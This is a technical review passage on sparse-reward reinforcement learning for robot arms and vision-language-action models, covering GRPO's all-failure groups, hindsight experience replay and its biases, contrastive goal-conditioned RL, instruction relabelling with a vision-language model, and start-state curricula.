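Many current methods for training VLA models have no critic, but they stall for the same reason. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs the policy several times on the same instruction and compares the results. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual version, in which each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0 and an *advantage*:

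advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In practice, a small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes actions from attempts with positive advantages more likely and actions from attempts with negative advantages less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient from the reward.

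If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)⁸. This is 17% at p = 0.2, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 32 attempts per group at p = 0.01, the share of all-failure groups drops to 72%, but each group takes four times as many episodes. The average number of episodes needed to get a group with at least one success rises slightly, from 103 to 116.

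Xu and colleagues observed the extreme case in simulation, where their VLA model initially never succeeded at the instruction "close the microwave". GRPO discarded nearly all of its groups, and success stayed at zero. Late in training, the robot was still repeatedly approaching the same mug in much the same way. On a set of altered benchmark tasks where the model always had some initial success, GRPO kept 20–40% of its groups after a filter that also removed groups with very high rewards.

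Experiments outside robotics suggest the same thing. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods all stayed at zero on a language-model task when the starting model never found a correct answer, even though two of them estimated the value of intermediate steps and ran for about five times as long. All four solved an easier version on which the model started at about 20%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative test performance. That fits the explanation, though a weaker model would also fail every attempt on more problems.

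Even when a group includes a success, all its failures get the same negative advantage. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) points out that a robot that grasps and carries an object but misses the final placement is penalized as much as one that never achieves a stable grasp. The update therefore discourages the near miss's good grasp along with its bad placement.

### What makes success rarer

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew et al., 2017) states that finding a reward becomes exponentially harder as the task gets longer or the robot's actions have more dimensions. Length matters most when the arm can't recover from a mistake. If it has a 95% chance of avoiding a fatal error at each step, it gets through 50 steps 7.7% of the time and 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. But if the arm can recover and try again, a longer time limit raises p.

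Random movement also covers distance slowly, because the steps partly cancel out. If each action moved the gripper 1 cm in a random direction, it would typically be about 7 cm from its starting point after 50 steps. The block in FetchPush starts at least 10 cm from the gripper.

When a task has several stages, p is the product of the success rates at each stage. If an untrained arm reaches the block in half of its episodes, then grasps it 1% of the time, lifts it without dropping it 20% of the time, and puts it in the right place 5% of the time, p is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one success in 20,000 episodes. Raising the grasp rate from 1% to 10% would cut the average wait for a success to 2,000 episodes, while perfect reaching would only cut it to 10,000.

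Contact is often the hardest stage. The arm can't move the block until they touch, so a near miss leaves the block in the same place as a wild swing. After contact, small errors in position can completely change the outcome. To grasp and lift the block, the fingers must also be open around it, then close, then stay closed as the arm rises. Nair and colleagues put the chance of grasping an object with random actions close to zero, which is why HER without demonstrations never stacked two blocks in their experiments.

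If a block's final positions are spread fairly evenly over a table, the chance of a lucky hit is proportional to the area of the target circle, so halving the tolerance divides p by about four. For a target in mid-air, the chance is proportional to the volume of the target region, so halving the tolerance divides p by about eight. Requirements on rotation or speed reduce p further.

### What pretrained models change

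All of these calculations give much better odds of earning a reward when the policy starts with some skill. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to use imitation learning before reinforcement learning, since copying demonstrations raises a large model's success rate enough for a sparse reward to improve it further. Li and colleagues' VLA model, for instance, already succeeded at moving a can 28% of the time when reinforcement learning began.

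*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports success rates by task for OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, after fine-tuning on household tasks. It placed a book in a desk caddy in 80% of attempts, put a mug in a microwave and closed the door in 36%, and put two moka pots on a stove in 12%. Even at 12%, only about 36% of groups of eight attempts would have no successes. These are long tasks with several contacts, and an untrained policy would have almost no chance at any of them.

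An average success rate can hide tasks that the robot never completes. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) tested a fine-tuned π0.5 model on 14 tasks, most of which require the robot to remember something it can no longer see. The model had no memory of earlier images, and its success rate averaged 21%. If the rate were 21% on every task, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. If it were 42% on half the tasks and 0% on the rest, the average would be the same, but just over half of the groups would contain no successes, and the tasks at 0% would never improve.

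A pretrained policy can also have p near zero on a task that combines familiar parts in a new way. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on nine tasks with a real Franka arm, then asked it to put a green container in a bowl. At first it never succeeded, and it often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction.

A VLA model can help even when it is not the policy being trained. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), PPO often learned nothing useful from simplified, sparse rewards within a practical budget. Training went better when a VLA model's suggestions guided PPO's actions early on, and performance often kept improving after the guidance stopped.

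The rewards have changed less than the starting policies. _π*0.6_ (2025) describes a VLA model that learns from its own experience with a reward of −1 per step, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failed one. The penalty removes the incentive described earlier to knock a block off the table to end the episode quickly.

### Making the estimate

An engineer can estimate p by running the starting policy on the real task, with the same success test and time limit as training, and counting successes separately for each task. The policy should act with the same randomness as in training. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows why, using an agent that operates web pages. GRPO raised success by 22 points on ten tasks where the agent succeeded more often by sampling its actions than by always taking the most likely one. On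 tasks the agent had already mastered, the best gain was 3.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The success probability p may be above zero even if every test attempt fails. After 100 failures in a row, p could still be as high as 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval (about 3/n for n failures in a row). The Franka arm had a measured success rate of 0%, yet GRPO reached 22% within 160 attempts using only a person's judgement of success or failure, so some of those attempts must have succeeded.

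The table converts p into the time needed for 50 successes, an arbitrary but modest number, at 30 seconds per attempt on a real robot, including the time to reset the scene.

| p | Average wait for first success | Groups of eight that all fail | Attempts for 50 successes | Time on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 attempts | 17% | 250 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 66% | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 92% | 5,000 | 42 hours |
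| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% | 50,000 | 17 days |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 500,000 | 174 days |

These figures assume p stays constant. It should rise once the policy starts to learn, but it can fall if the policy settles into repeating one failure, as it did with the microwave.

At a success rate of 5% or more, the sparse reward alone is a reasonable first choice, even on a real robot. Around 1% it may still work, but most of the robot's time will produce no signal. Below that, whether it is practical depends on the simulator. A thousand simulated arms running two-second episodes at normal speed would complete 500,000 attempts in about 17 minutes. At p = 0.01%, that gives about 50 successes on average, so even this rate can be practical for a small policy that runs quickly. However, the bit-flipping result suggests that a policy with many different goals may need far more than 50. If the number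 of attempts available is unlikely to produce even a handful of successes, it is better to change the reward, the starting policy or the practice conditions than to train for longer.

The same trial runs can help with that choice if the engineer also records whether the arm moved the block. If the arm often moves the block to the wrong place, the runs provide plenty of data for hindsight relabelling, even when p is zero. If the arm never touches the block, the achieved goal is always the block's starting position, and relabelling can teach the arm only to leave the block there.

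## Learning from failed attempts by relabelling their goals

When a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, the attempt still shows how to get a block to that spot. Hindsight experience replay (HER) uses this by storing the attempt a second time, with the spot the block reached as the goal. This changes the goal and the rewards, but not the recorded movements or the success test. The robot can learn the wrong behaviour from relabelled attempts if the block ended up where it did by chance, or if the arm never touched it.

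### The algorithm

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a loop that comes down to five steps:

1. Choose a start state and a goal, and run the policy for one episode with some random noise in its actions.
2. Store every transition with the original goal and the reward it earned.
3. Pick one or more extra goals that the episode actually reached. The simplest choice is the block's final position.
4. For each extra goal, recompute the reward of every transition and store the transition again with that goal.
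5. Train the critic and the actor on random batches from the replay buffer, then start again.

The fourth step is valid because the goal affects what the arm does but not how the block responds. However, it requires an off-policy algorithm.

Plappert and colleagues designed the Fetch tasks to support relabelling. At every step, the tasks return the achieved and desired goals separately, and other programs can call the reward function with a substitute goal. Any input that depends on the goal must also change. For example, the 2017 policy received the target's position relative to the block, which must be recomputed when a transition is relabelled.

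Relabelling also requires that the goal affect the scene only through the robot's actions, which is easy to guarantee in a simulator but harder elsewhere. If a person steadies the block only when the target is near the table's edge, the block's recorded motion depends directly on the goal. Relabelling the attempt with a target in the middle of the table then misrepresents what would have happened, because the person would not have steadied the block.

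### A five-step push

Suppose a block sits at 0 cm on a straight track and its target is at 40 cm. The arm makes five moves. The first brings the gripper to the block, and the other four push the block to 20 cm. As in FetchPush, the goal counts as reached when the block is less than 5 cm from it.

| Step | Block after the step | Reward, original goal (40 cm) | Reward, final position as goal (20 cm) | Reward, position after step 3 as goal (10 cm) |
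|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 cm | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 20 cm | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Every reward in the episode is −1 under the original goal, but changing the goal to 20 cm gives the episode two successes, and the Bellman equation can pass their value back to earlier moves. If the arm can keep the block near 20 cm afterwards, even the first move, which did not shift the block, has a value of −2.94. This is far higher than the value of a swing through empty air, which approaches −50.

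In the last column, the block reaches 10 cm and then overshoots, so the final two moves count as failures. The critic learns from them that an arm aiming for 10 cm should have stopped pushing.

None of these records shows how to reach 40 cm, but the networks take the goal as an input and tend to give similar outputs for similar goals, so learning to reach 20 cm also improves their initial outputs for 25 cm. The noise will make some later attempts end at 25 or 30 cm, and those positions become extra goals too. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the practice goals start with ones that random movement can reach and get harder as the policy improves, without anyone arranging the order.

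### What the 2017 experiments found

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on pushing, sliding, and pick-and-place tasks with a simulated Fetch arm. They trained each method with the sparse reward five times, using different random seeds. An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three tasks almost perfectly, while DDPG alone solved none.

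In the pick-and-place experiments, every target was in the air. Half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not otherwise train a successful policy. An arm that never lifts the box only achieves goals on the table, so relabelling gives it no examples of a box in the air. The researchers later found that they didn't need to start episodes with the box in the gripper if some targets were on the table and others in the air.

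They also compared four ways to choose the extra goals:

| Strategy | Extra goals for each transition |
|---|---|
| *final* | the goal achieved at the end of the episode |
| *future* | k goals achieved later in the same episode |
| *episode* | k goals achieved at any time in the same episode |
| *random* | k goals achieved at any time in training so far |

All the strategies except *random* solved pushing and pick and place almost perfectly at every tested value of k. *Random* probably did worse because most positions from other episodes are places where this episode's block never went, so the recomputed rewards are still −1. Only *future* solved sliding almost perfectly, and it did best with k at 4 or 8.

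Larger values of k made performance worse. With k = 4, a fifth of the buffer still has the original goals, but with k = 16 only about 6% does. The policy then trains almost entirely on goals it happened to reach rather than the ones it has to reach in use.

Even when every episode had the same target, DDPG with HER did much better than DDPG alone, although it learned more slowly than when the targets varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore advise training on many goals even if only one matters. For example, an engineer whose robot has to fill a single fixed bin could move the simulated bin around during training.

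Finally, they ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical Fetch robot, with a separate neural network estimating the box's position from camera images. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact positions from the simulator and failed when the estimates were slightly off. After retraining with random noise in the observations (a standard deviation of 1 cm), it succeeded in 5 of 5. This explanation for the early failures is plausible, but ten trials are few. If the noise had made no difference, all three failures would still have occurred in the first five trials about 8% of the time.

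The simulated results have held up better than most from that period. A year later, Plappert and colleagues trained five more policies per task on the revised Fetch tasks, and DDPG with HER again clearly beat DDPG alone on every task except reaching, which every method solved. On the harder tasks with a 24-joint robot hand, HER produced only partly successful policies, and turning a pen remained largely unsolved. Training each Fetch policy for pushing or pick and place took 95,000 episodes, or about 53 hours of simulated motion. HER therefore makes sparse rewards usable, but it requires an amount of practice that few people would attempt on a real arm.

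### When luck decides the outcome

Suppose a robot arm has to get a puck into a specified tray, either red or blue. It can push the puck carefully, which takes ten steps and always works, or flick it, which immediately lands it in one of the trays at random, with equal odds. A flicked puck can't be retrieved. With the usual rewards, pushing is worth about −8.3. A flick is worth 0 if the puck lands in the correct tray and −50 if it doesn't, or −25 on average, so the arm should push.

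Now suppose the arm flicks 200 times during training, 100 with red as the goal and 100 with blue. Half of each hundred land in red. The original records for the red goal contain 50 successes and 50 failures. Relabelling adds more records for the red goal, but only from flicks that landed in red, so all are successes.

| Relabelled copies of each transition (k) | Records with red as the goal | Share that succeed | Apparent value of a flick |
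|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | −25 |
| 1 | 200 | 75% | −12.5 |
| 4 | 500 | 90% | −5 |
| 8 | 900 | 94% | −2.8 |

At k = 4 or 8, the settings that did best in 2017, flicking has a higher estimated value than pushing, so an arm that chooses actions by these estimates will always flick and will miss half the time.

Plappert and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2018, using an imaginary action that takes the agent to a random state and ends the episode, but they had not noticed it in practice. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, then proved that HER overestimates the value of such an action in any environment with finitely many states. They also proved that HER has no such bias in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, if every goal can be reached from every start. This helps explain HER's success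 in simulated pushing. On a real table, a patch of grease or a slipping grip may change the outcome, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the error as survivorship bias and correct it by weighting the records. Their method draws a fraction α of the extra goals at random and the rest in hindsight, and gives each record the weight

w = P(goal before) / [α × P(goal before) + (1 − α) × P(goal after)].

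"P(goal before)" is the probability that hindsight relabelling will select this goal, given only the state and action, and "P(goal after)" is that probability given the next state as well.

In the tray example, the probability that red will become the hindsight goal is 0.5 before the puck lands. Afterwards, it is 1 if the puck is in red and 0 if it is in blue. With α = 0.5, a success has a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = ⅔ and a failure has a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Out of 100 records with red as the goal, 50 had their goal chosen at random, and half of those are successes. The other 50 had it chosen in hindsight, and all are successes. The 75 successes have a total weight of 50, and so do the 25 failures, which restores the true success rate of 50%.

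On a real task nobody knows these probabilities, so a neural network has to learn them. Each update needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as in HER. Schramm and colleagues also limit how large or small the weights can get, which makes training steadier but leaves some bias.

In their simulated driving task with a traffic light, the bias led HER to learn a policy that ran the red light, while the corrected method learned to wait. A simulated robot that threw a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind, hit it 75% of the time with the correction and 55% without. On a physical wheeled robot whose shorter route was sometimes blocked, the corrected policy reached 6 of 10 goals and the HER policy 4 of 10. That difference alone could easily be chance, but in simulation the success rates were nearly 100% and about 50%. The two methods performed equally well on Fetch reaching, pushing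 and sliding, as the theory predicts for tasks with little randomness.

Blier and Ollivier directly calculate the reward's average contribution in the limit as the goal tolerance shrinks to zero, so their algorithms can learn without first achieving a success. The algorithms are unbiased even when outcomes are random, but their estimates vary more than HER's, and the original tests used only toy environments.

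Speeding up HER with *multi-step returns* can introduce a separate bias. These returns add up the rewards of several recorded steps before adding the critic's estimate, so information about success travels back through the episode faster. After relabelling, though, the recorded steps come from an arm that was pursuing a different goal, so their sum can understate what an arm pursuing the new goal would earn. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, found that this bias can lead to poor performance in many environments. Their multi-step version, which corrects for the bias, needed significantly less data than HER on a range of robotic tasks.

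### When the arm never touched the object

When the arm never touches the block, relabelling makes the block's unchanged position the goal, so the episode receives the maximum reward of 0 at every step. If 90 of the first 100 episodes are misses like this, 90% of the relabelled episodes train the arm to leave the block alone. That behaviour is correct only when the block is already on target, which is rare in use.

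*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case from air hockey. The robot has to hit a puck to a target in the upper half of the table, and the episode ends if the puck reaches the robot's own edge. Whenever the robot misses the puck, HER relabels the attempt as a success at getting the puck to that edge. The relabelled data therefore reward missing, even though the robot will never be given that edge as a goal.

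Chuck and colleagues address this by relabelling only the episodes in which the robot affected the object. Checking whether the object moved is enough for a block that stays put until something pushes it, but not for an air hockey puck, which moves anyway. They therefore train a model to predict an object's motion with and without another object present. If the puck's actual motion would have been much less likely without the paddle, the paddle affected it. Their program then looks for moments when a chain of such effects links the robot's action to the target object, and takes extra goals only from those moments.

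Agents using this filter learned at least as fast as those using the alternatives, and up to four times as fast, in simulated block pushing, air hockey, a kitchen and a simpler world of colliding shapes. The model that judged what had affected what was wrong about 5% of the time in block pushing and 11% in air hockey, on tests where contacts made up half of the cases. The filter still worked about as well with the model's judgments as with the true contacts from the simulator.

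Other methods keep every episode but replay the informative ones more often. In *Contact Energy Based Hindsight Experience Prioritization*, Sayar, Bing and colleagues (2023) put touch sensors on both sides of the gripper. At each step, they multiplied the contact force by the distance the object moved, so pressing hard on a block that stayed still scored zero. They also capped large values, because a crash into the table can produce a large force without being useful for learning. Their method learned faster than plain HER on harder versions of Fetch pushing and pick and place, and a policy trained with it completed a pick-and-place task on a real Franka arm.

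Sayar and colleagues also note that hindsight goals tend to cluster around the object's starting position. If the real targets are far away, the arm may become good at short pushes but still get no useful signal about long ones.

Relabelling makes a success test easier to learn from, whether or not the test is correct. The arm that met its goal by moving the table had trained with HER. Each time it accidentally shoved the table, the block's measured position would have changed, giving the arm another "success" to learn from.

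### Learning about every goal at once

The error in the tray example comes from choosing goals based on the flicks' outcomes. If the algorithm instead scored every flick against both trays, the estimate for the red goal would include all 200 flicks, 100 of them failures, and would be correct without any weights. Kaelbling's 1993 method did this with a table. With a neural network that takes the goal as an input, the computation grows with the number of goals, so most later methods have used only a few goals per transition.

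*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* reduces the computation needed to learn about every goal by making the goal part of the network's output. The network takes only the state as input and produces a Q-value for every combination of goal and action, so a single pass updates the estimates for all goals. To act, the agent uses the Q-values for its current goal. With 512 goals, this ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times as fast as relabelling each transition with every goal.

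Because the goal is not an input, the network has to estimate values for all 512 goals at once, and it often did worse than ordinary methods on easy goals. The researchers therefore trained a second, ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. The first network learns rough values for rare goals from episodes that reached them by accident. These estimates are often good enough to reach a hard goal occasionally, and the second network learns a more precise policy from those successes.

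The pair did far better than HER on a version of the computer game Craftax with 512 goals, such as holding a certain number of stones or standing next to a furnace. On a simpler version with 136 goals, the all-goals network alone did worse than the same algorithm with HER. It beat HER in the smaller of two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot and roughly matched HER in the larger one.

None of these tests involved a robot arm, where requiring a finite list of goals would be a serious limit. A grid with 5 cm spacing covers a 30 cm square of table with 49 goals. Adding heights up to 45 cm at the same spacing raises the number to 490, and adding one angle of rotation in steps of 10 degrees raises it to 17,640. The method suits tasks with a moderate number of distinct outcomes better than tasks that require an object at an exact position and angle.

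### Reaching goals without a written reward

HER still needs a reward function and a tolerance. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang et al., 2022) presents a method that needs neither. It trains a critic on positive pairs, which combine a state and action with a later state from the same episode, and negative pairs, which combine them with a state drawn at random from the data. The critic encodes the state and action as one vector and the other state as a second vector, and learns to make the two match only for positive pairs.

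A critic that does this perfectly has the value

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g later | s, a) / P(g) ],

where the numerator is the probability (strictly, a probability density) of finding the system in state g at a later time, with sooner times counting more, and the denominator is how common g is in the data overall. Suppose a certain final position makes up 1% of all recorded states. If it makes up 4% of the states that follow one push and 2% of those that follow another, the critic gives the first push log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the second log 2 ≈ 0.69. The policy learns to choose the first.

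Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this value is a Q-function, apart from the logarithm and a factor that is the same for every action. The reward for that Q-function is the probability of reaching the goal at the next step. They suggest that hindsight relabelling, usually treated as an addition to a reinforcement learning algorithm, can be seen as an algorithm by itself. The contrastive version also handles luck better in principle, because it estimates how often the red tray follows a flick and so would not mistake an even chance for a certainty.

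The proof is limited, however, because the Q-function describes the average behaviour in the data, which comes from attempts at many different goals, rather than the behaviour of a policy committed to one goal. Proving that the whole procedure converges required an extra step that discards some of the training examples. In experiments, the method generally succeeded more often than earlier methods even without this step, including on tasks where the policy saw only images.

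A person still has to choose what the goal describes, and some goals don't suit contrastive learning. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* points out that this method assumes each state corresponds to one goal. An instruction such as "wash up the dishes" breaks this assumption, because many final states satisfy it and each of those states also satisfies other instructions.

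Later work greatly improved the approach by using deeper networks. Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained contrastive networks with up to 1,024 layers and measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the robot spent near its goal. Compared with four-layer networks, deeper ones multiplied this number by two to five in manipulation tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest multiples are partly due to how badly the four-layer networks did. The deep version still beat all the baselines, which included two algorithms with HER, in 8 of 10 tasks.

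Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising smoothly. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked. With 256 layers, it got over a maze wall that stood between it and its goal. According to Princeton's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, it did so to reach the goal faster than by walking round.

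The goal did not include the wall. Dropping the written reward avoids badly weighted reward terms, but an incomplete goal still allows behaviour that the designer may not want.

### Relabelling instructions

A VLA model receives its goal as a sentence, and no simple formula turns the final state of a table into a sentence describing what the robot did. Most states don't correspond to an instruction. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) dealt with this by detecting interactions with objects and describing only those moments. Other researchers relabelled fixed collections of recordings with new sentences.

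Xu and colleagues applied the idea during live training in July 2026 with a method called Learning from Hindsight. It builds on GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The method uses a *vision-language model*, which answers written questions about images or video, in two roles.

Suppose the instruction is "put the green container in the bowl" and all eight attempts fail. The program picks one of the failures at random and gives the vision-language model its video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model judges whether the gripper visibly touched anything. If not, it outputs "Nothing", and the program sets all eight attempts aside. Otherwise, the model writes a short instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".

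The program then asks the model whether the robot in each of the eight videos fully completed the new instruction. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "unsure" earns 0.5 and "no" earns 0. All eight attempts share the new instruction because GRPO compares attempts with one another, and scores for different instructions would not be comparable. If three attempts get a yes, one an unsure and four a no, their advantages are about 1.2, 0.1 and −0.9 respectively, whereas all eight advantages were 0 under the original instruction.

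The program relabels every group with an average reward below 0.8, so a group with a few successes can still be relabelled. It also continues training on the original instruction and limits how much the relabelled groups can contribute to an update.

#### Correcting for the change of instruction

The robot chose its actions while following the original instruction, so an update that uses the new instruction has to correct for the difference. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. The product quickly becomes too small to be useful. The typical ratio for a single step was 0.94, which raised to the power of 100 is about 0.002. In the data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

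Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step. This keeps the updates stable but introduces some bias, because it ignores that a robot following the new instruction would probably have reached a different situation by then. In their tests, this worked better than the exact correction, which did worse than GRPO with no relabelling.

#### Results

The main simulated test used 40 tasks with new instructions in scenes that the π0.5 model had been trained on. Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's best result after 6 training steps instead of about 30, using about a fifth as many attempts. These results measure improvement relative to each task's starting success rate, which gives heavy weight to tasks that start near zero. For example, a rise from 2% to 10% counts four times as much as a rise from 50% to 100%. The difference could be smaller in plain success rates. On one set of ten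 tasks, Learning from Hindsight had a success rate of 29% after 20 steps, compared with 23% for GRPO.

The gain was largest where GRPO had no successful attempts to learn from. On "close the microwave", GRPO stayed at 0% success, while Learning from Hindsight reached 60% within 60 steps, having practised relabelled tasks such as opening the microwave door and putting the mug inside. A trained version later reached 94%.

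Several checks suggest that accurate relabelling was responsible for the improvement. Shuffling the new instructions between groups, while keeping the same videos and rewards, cut success on the microwave task from 94% to zero. Rewording the original instruction, rescoring the attempts without changing the instruction, and assigning random rewards each brought little improvement over GRPO. Taking more training steps on the same attempts did not close the gap either.

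On the real Franka arm, Learning from Hindsight raised success at the green-container task from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. Based on the listed settings, each evaluation appears to have used 32 test attempts, so these would be 18 and 7 successes. Luck in the test attempts alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But each method was trained only once, on one task, and a second run might have given quite different numbers.

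The task suited the method. The robot tended to grab the tape, which was a *wrong-object failure*: it performed the requested action on an object other than the one named. GRPO could only discourage this, but relabelling paired the same movement with the word "tape", which may have helped the policy connect words with objects.

#### Where the labels go wrong

A vision-language model can describe things that did not happen. In one published example, the robot was supposed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model relabelled the attempt as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl. The second question catches some of these mistakes, but the same model answers both questions, so it may misread a video the same way twice. Removing any of the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer made training less efficient. HER avoids this kind of mislabelling in simulation because the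 program reads the achieved goal directly from the state.

Labelling and scoring also took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end GPUs, although a model roughly an eighth of the size kept most of the benefit. The delay is tolerable for a real robot, whose 32 attempts per step can involve up to 16 minutes of motion.

Any kind of relabelling can only use what the robot happens to do. Xu and colleagues found that more noise in the robot's actions made the attempts more varied and the relabelling more useful, until the movements became too incoherent to describe.

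## Choosing start states, practice goals and demonstrations

If an arm never grasps a brick, there are no grasps to relabel. An engineer can make successes more common without changing the success test by starting some episodes partway through the task, choosing goals that the arm already reaches occasionally, or having a person demonstrate the task. The available methods depend mostly on whether the engineer has a simulator that can start from any state, a recording of the task done properly, or someone to watch the robot while it trains.

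### Why the starting point matters

Suppose an arm has to grasp a brick, carry it to a second brick and press it into place, and has a 10% chance of passing each stage. It succeeds once in 1,000 episodes when it starts from the beginning, but once in ten when the brick starts above its target. An engineer can train the last stage first, then move the start back one stage at a time.

| Where the episode starts | What the arm has already learned | Chance of success | Episodes per success |
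|---|---|---|---|
| The beginning | Nothing | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Before the last stage | Nothing | 10% | 10 |
| Before the middle stage | The last stage, to 90% | 9% | 11 |
| The beginning | The last two stages, to 90% each | 8.1% | 12 |

If the arm needs 50 successes at each step and its success rate doesn't improve while it collects them, the three steps take about 1,700 episodes in total. Collecting 50 successes from the beginning would take 50,000 episodes.

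This arithmetic assumes that skills learned from the engineer's starts still work when the arm reaches those states by itself. If the simulator always puts the brick squarely in the gripper but the arm's own grasps are crooked, the 90% success rate will fall when the arm performs the stages in sequence. If the engineer skips the middle stage, training only the last one before returning to the beginning, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The arm then still needs more than 100 episodes, on average, for each success.

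### Starting partway along a successful path

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested different start states on a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The flipped brick described earlier came from the same project. In the sparse-reward version of the start-state experiment, the arm earned 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained ten agents in each condition.

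No agent learned the full task when every episode began with both bricks on the table. With sparse rewards, other agents did learn half of it, either lifting a brick off the table or stacking a brick that started in the gripper. Popov and colleagues therefore mixed two hand-picked kinds of start, with both bricks on the table in some episodes and the first brick already in the gripper in others, but agents trained with the sparse reward still didn't learn the full task.

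They then used a controller they had already trained. In each episode, it moved the arm for a random number of steps, up to the number the whole task usually takes, and the learner continued from there. With these starts, all ten agents learned to stack from the sparse reward alone within a million transitions, which is less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots.

The difference probably arose because the hand-picked starts left a gap. An agent that began at the table had to reach, grasp and lift the brick before it was in any situation the other starts had taught it to handle. Starts along the controller's path covered the stages in between, so there was always one slightly earlier in the task than those the agent had mastered.

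Hand-picked start states can be enough for simpler tasks. Nair and colleagues explain that starting with the box already in the gripper worked in the 2017 HER experiments because an arm holding the box can move straight to any goal. A task with several objects may have no single start state that helps as much.

The controller moves the arm to each start, so the simulator doesn't have to jump to arbitrary states. Popov and colleagues point out that a human demonstrator could do the same on a real robot. But the controller or demonstrator must already be able to do at least part of the task.

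### Growing the starts backwards from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, needed only one example of the finished task, such as a ring at the bottom of its peg. A *curriculum* is a deliberate choice or ordering of start states, goals or tasks during training. Theirs runs in reverse:

1. Put the finished state in a list of start states.
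2. Reset the simulator to states from the list, take up to 50 random actions from each, and collect the states visited along the way. Pick 200 of these as new starts.
3. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy from these 300 starts and record how often it succeeds from each.
5. Keep the starts with success rates between 10% and 90%, and return to step 2 with those as the list.

Step 5 requires no extra attempts because the success rates come from the training episodes. The policy has little left to learn from starts with success rates above 90%. Starts below 10% rarely produce a reward, and the algorithm can find them again later, when the policy is better.

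Random actions are a safer way to generate new states than random changes to the arm's position, because any state the arm reaches by moving is physically possible. Directly changing a joint angle, even slightly, can put the gripper inside the peg.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg in one task, and insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it further in and turn it back in the other. Ordinary training, with starts spread over the whole test range, succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from starts very close to the goal. The reverse curriculum produced policies that succeeded from many distant starts. A version that skipped step 5 and grew outwards from every start learned more slowly.

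The method requires a simulator that can reset to any state. The task must also be roughly reversible, like placing a ring on a peg and unlike cracking an egg, because the random actions have to undo it.

### Choosing goals of middling difficulty

With a goal-conditioned policy, the engineer can instead keep the start state fixed and vary the goal. HER already has an implicit curriculum of this kind, but it doesn't choose which goal the arm attempts next. In a second 2017 paper, *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a separate network to propose goals.

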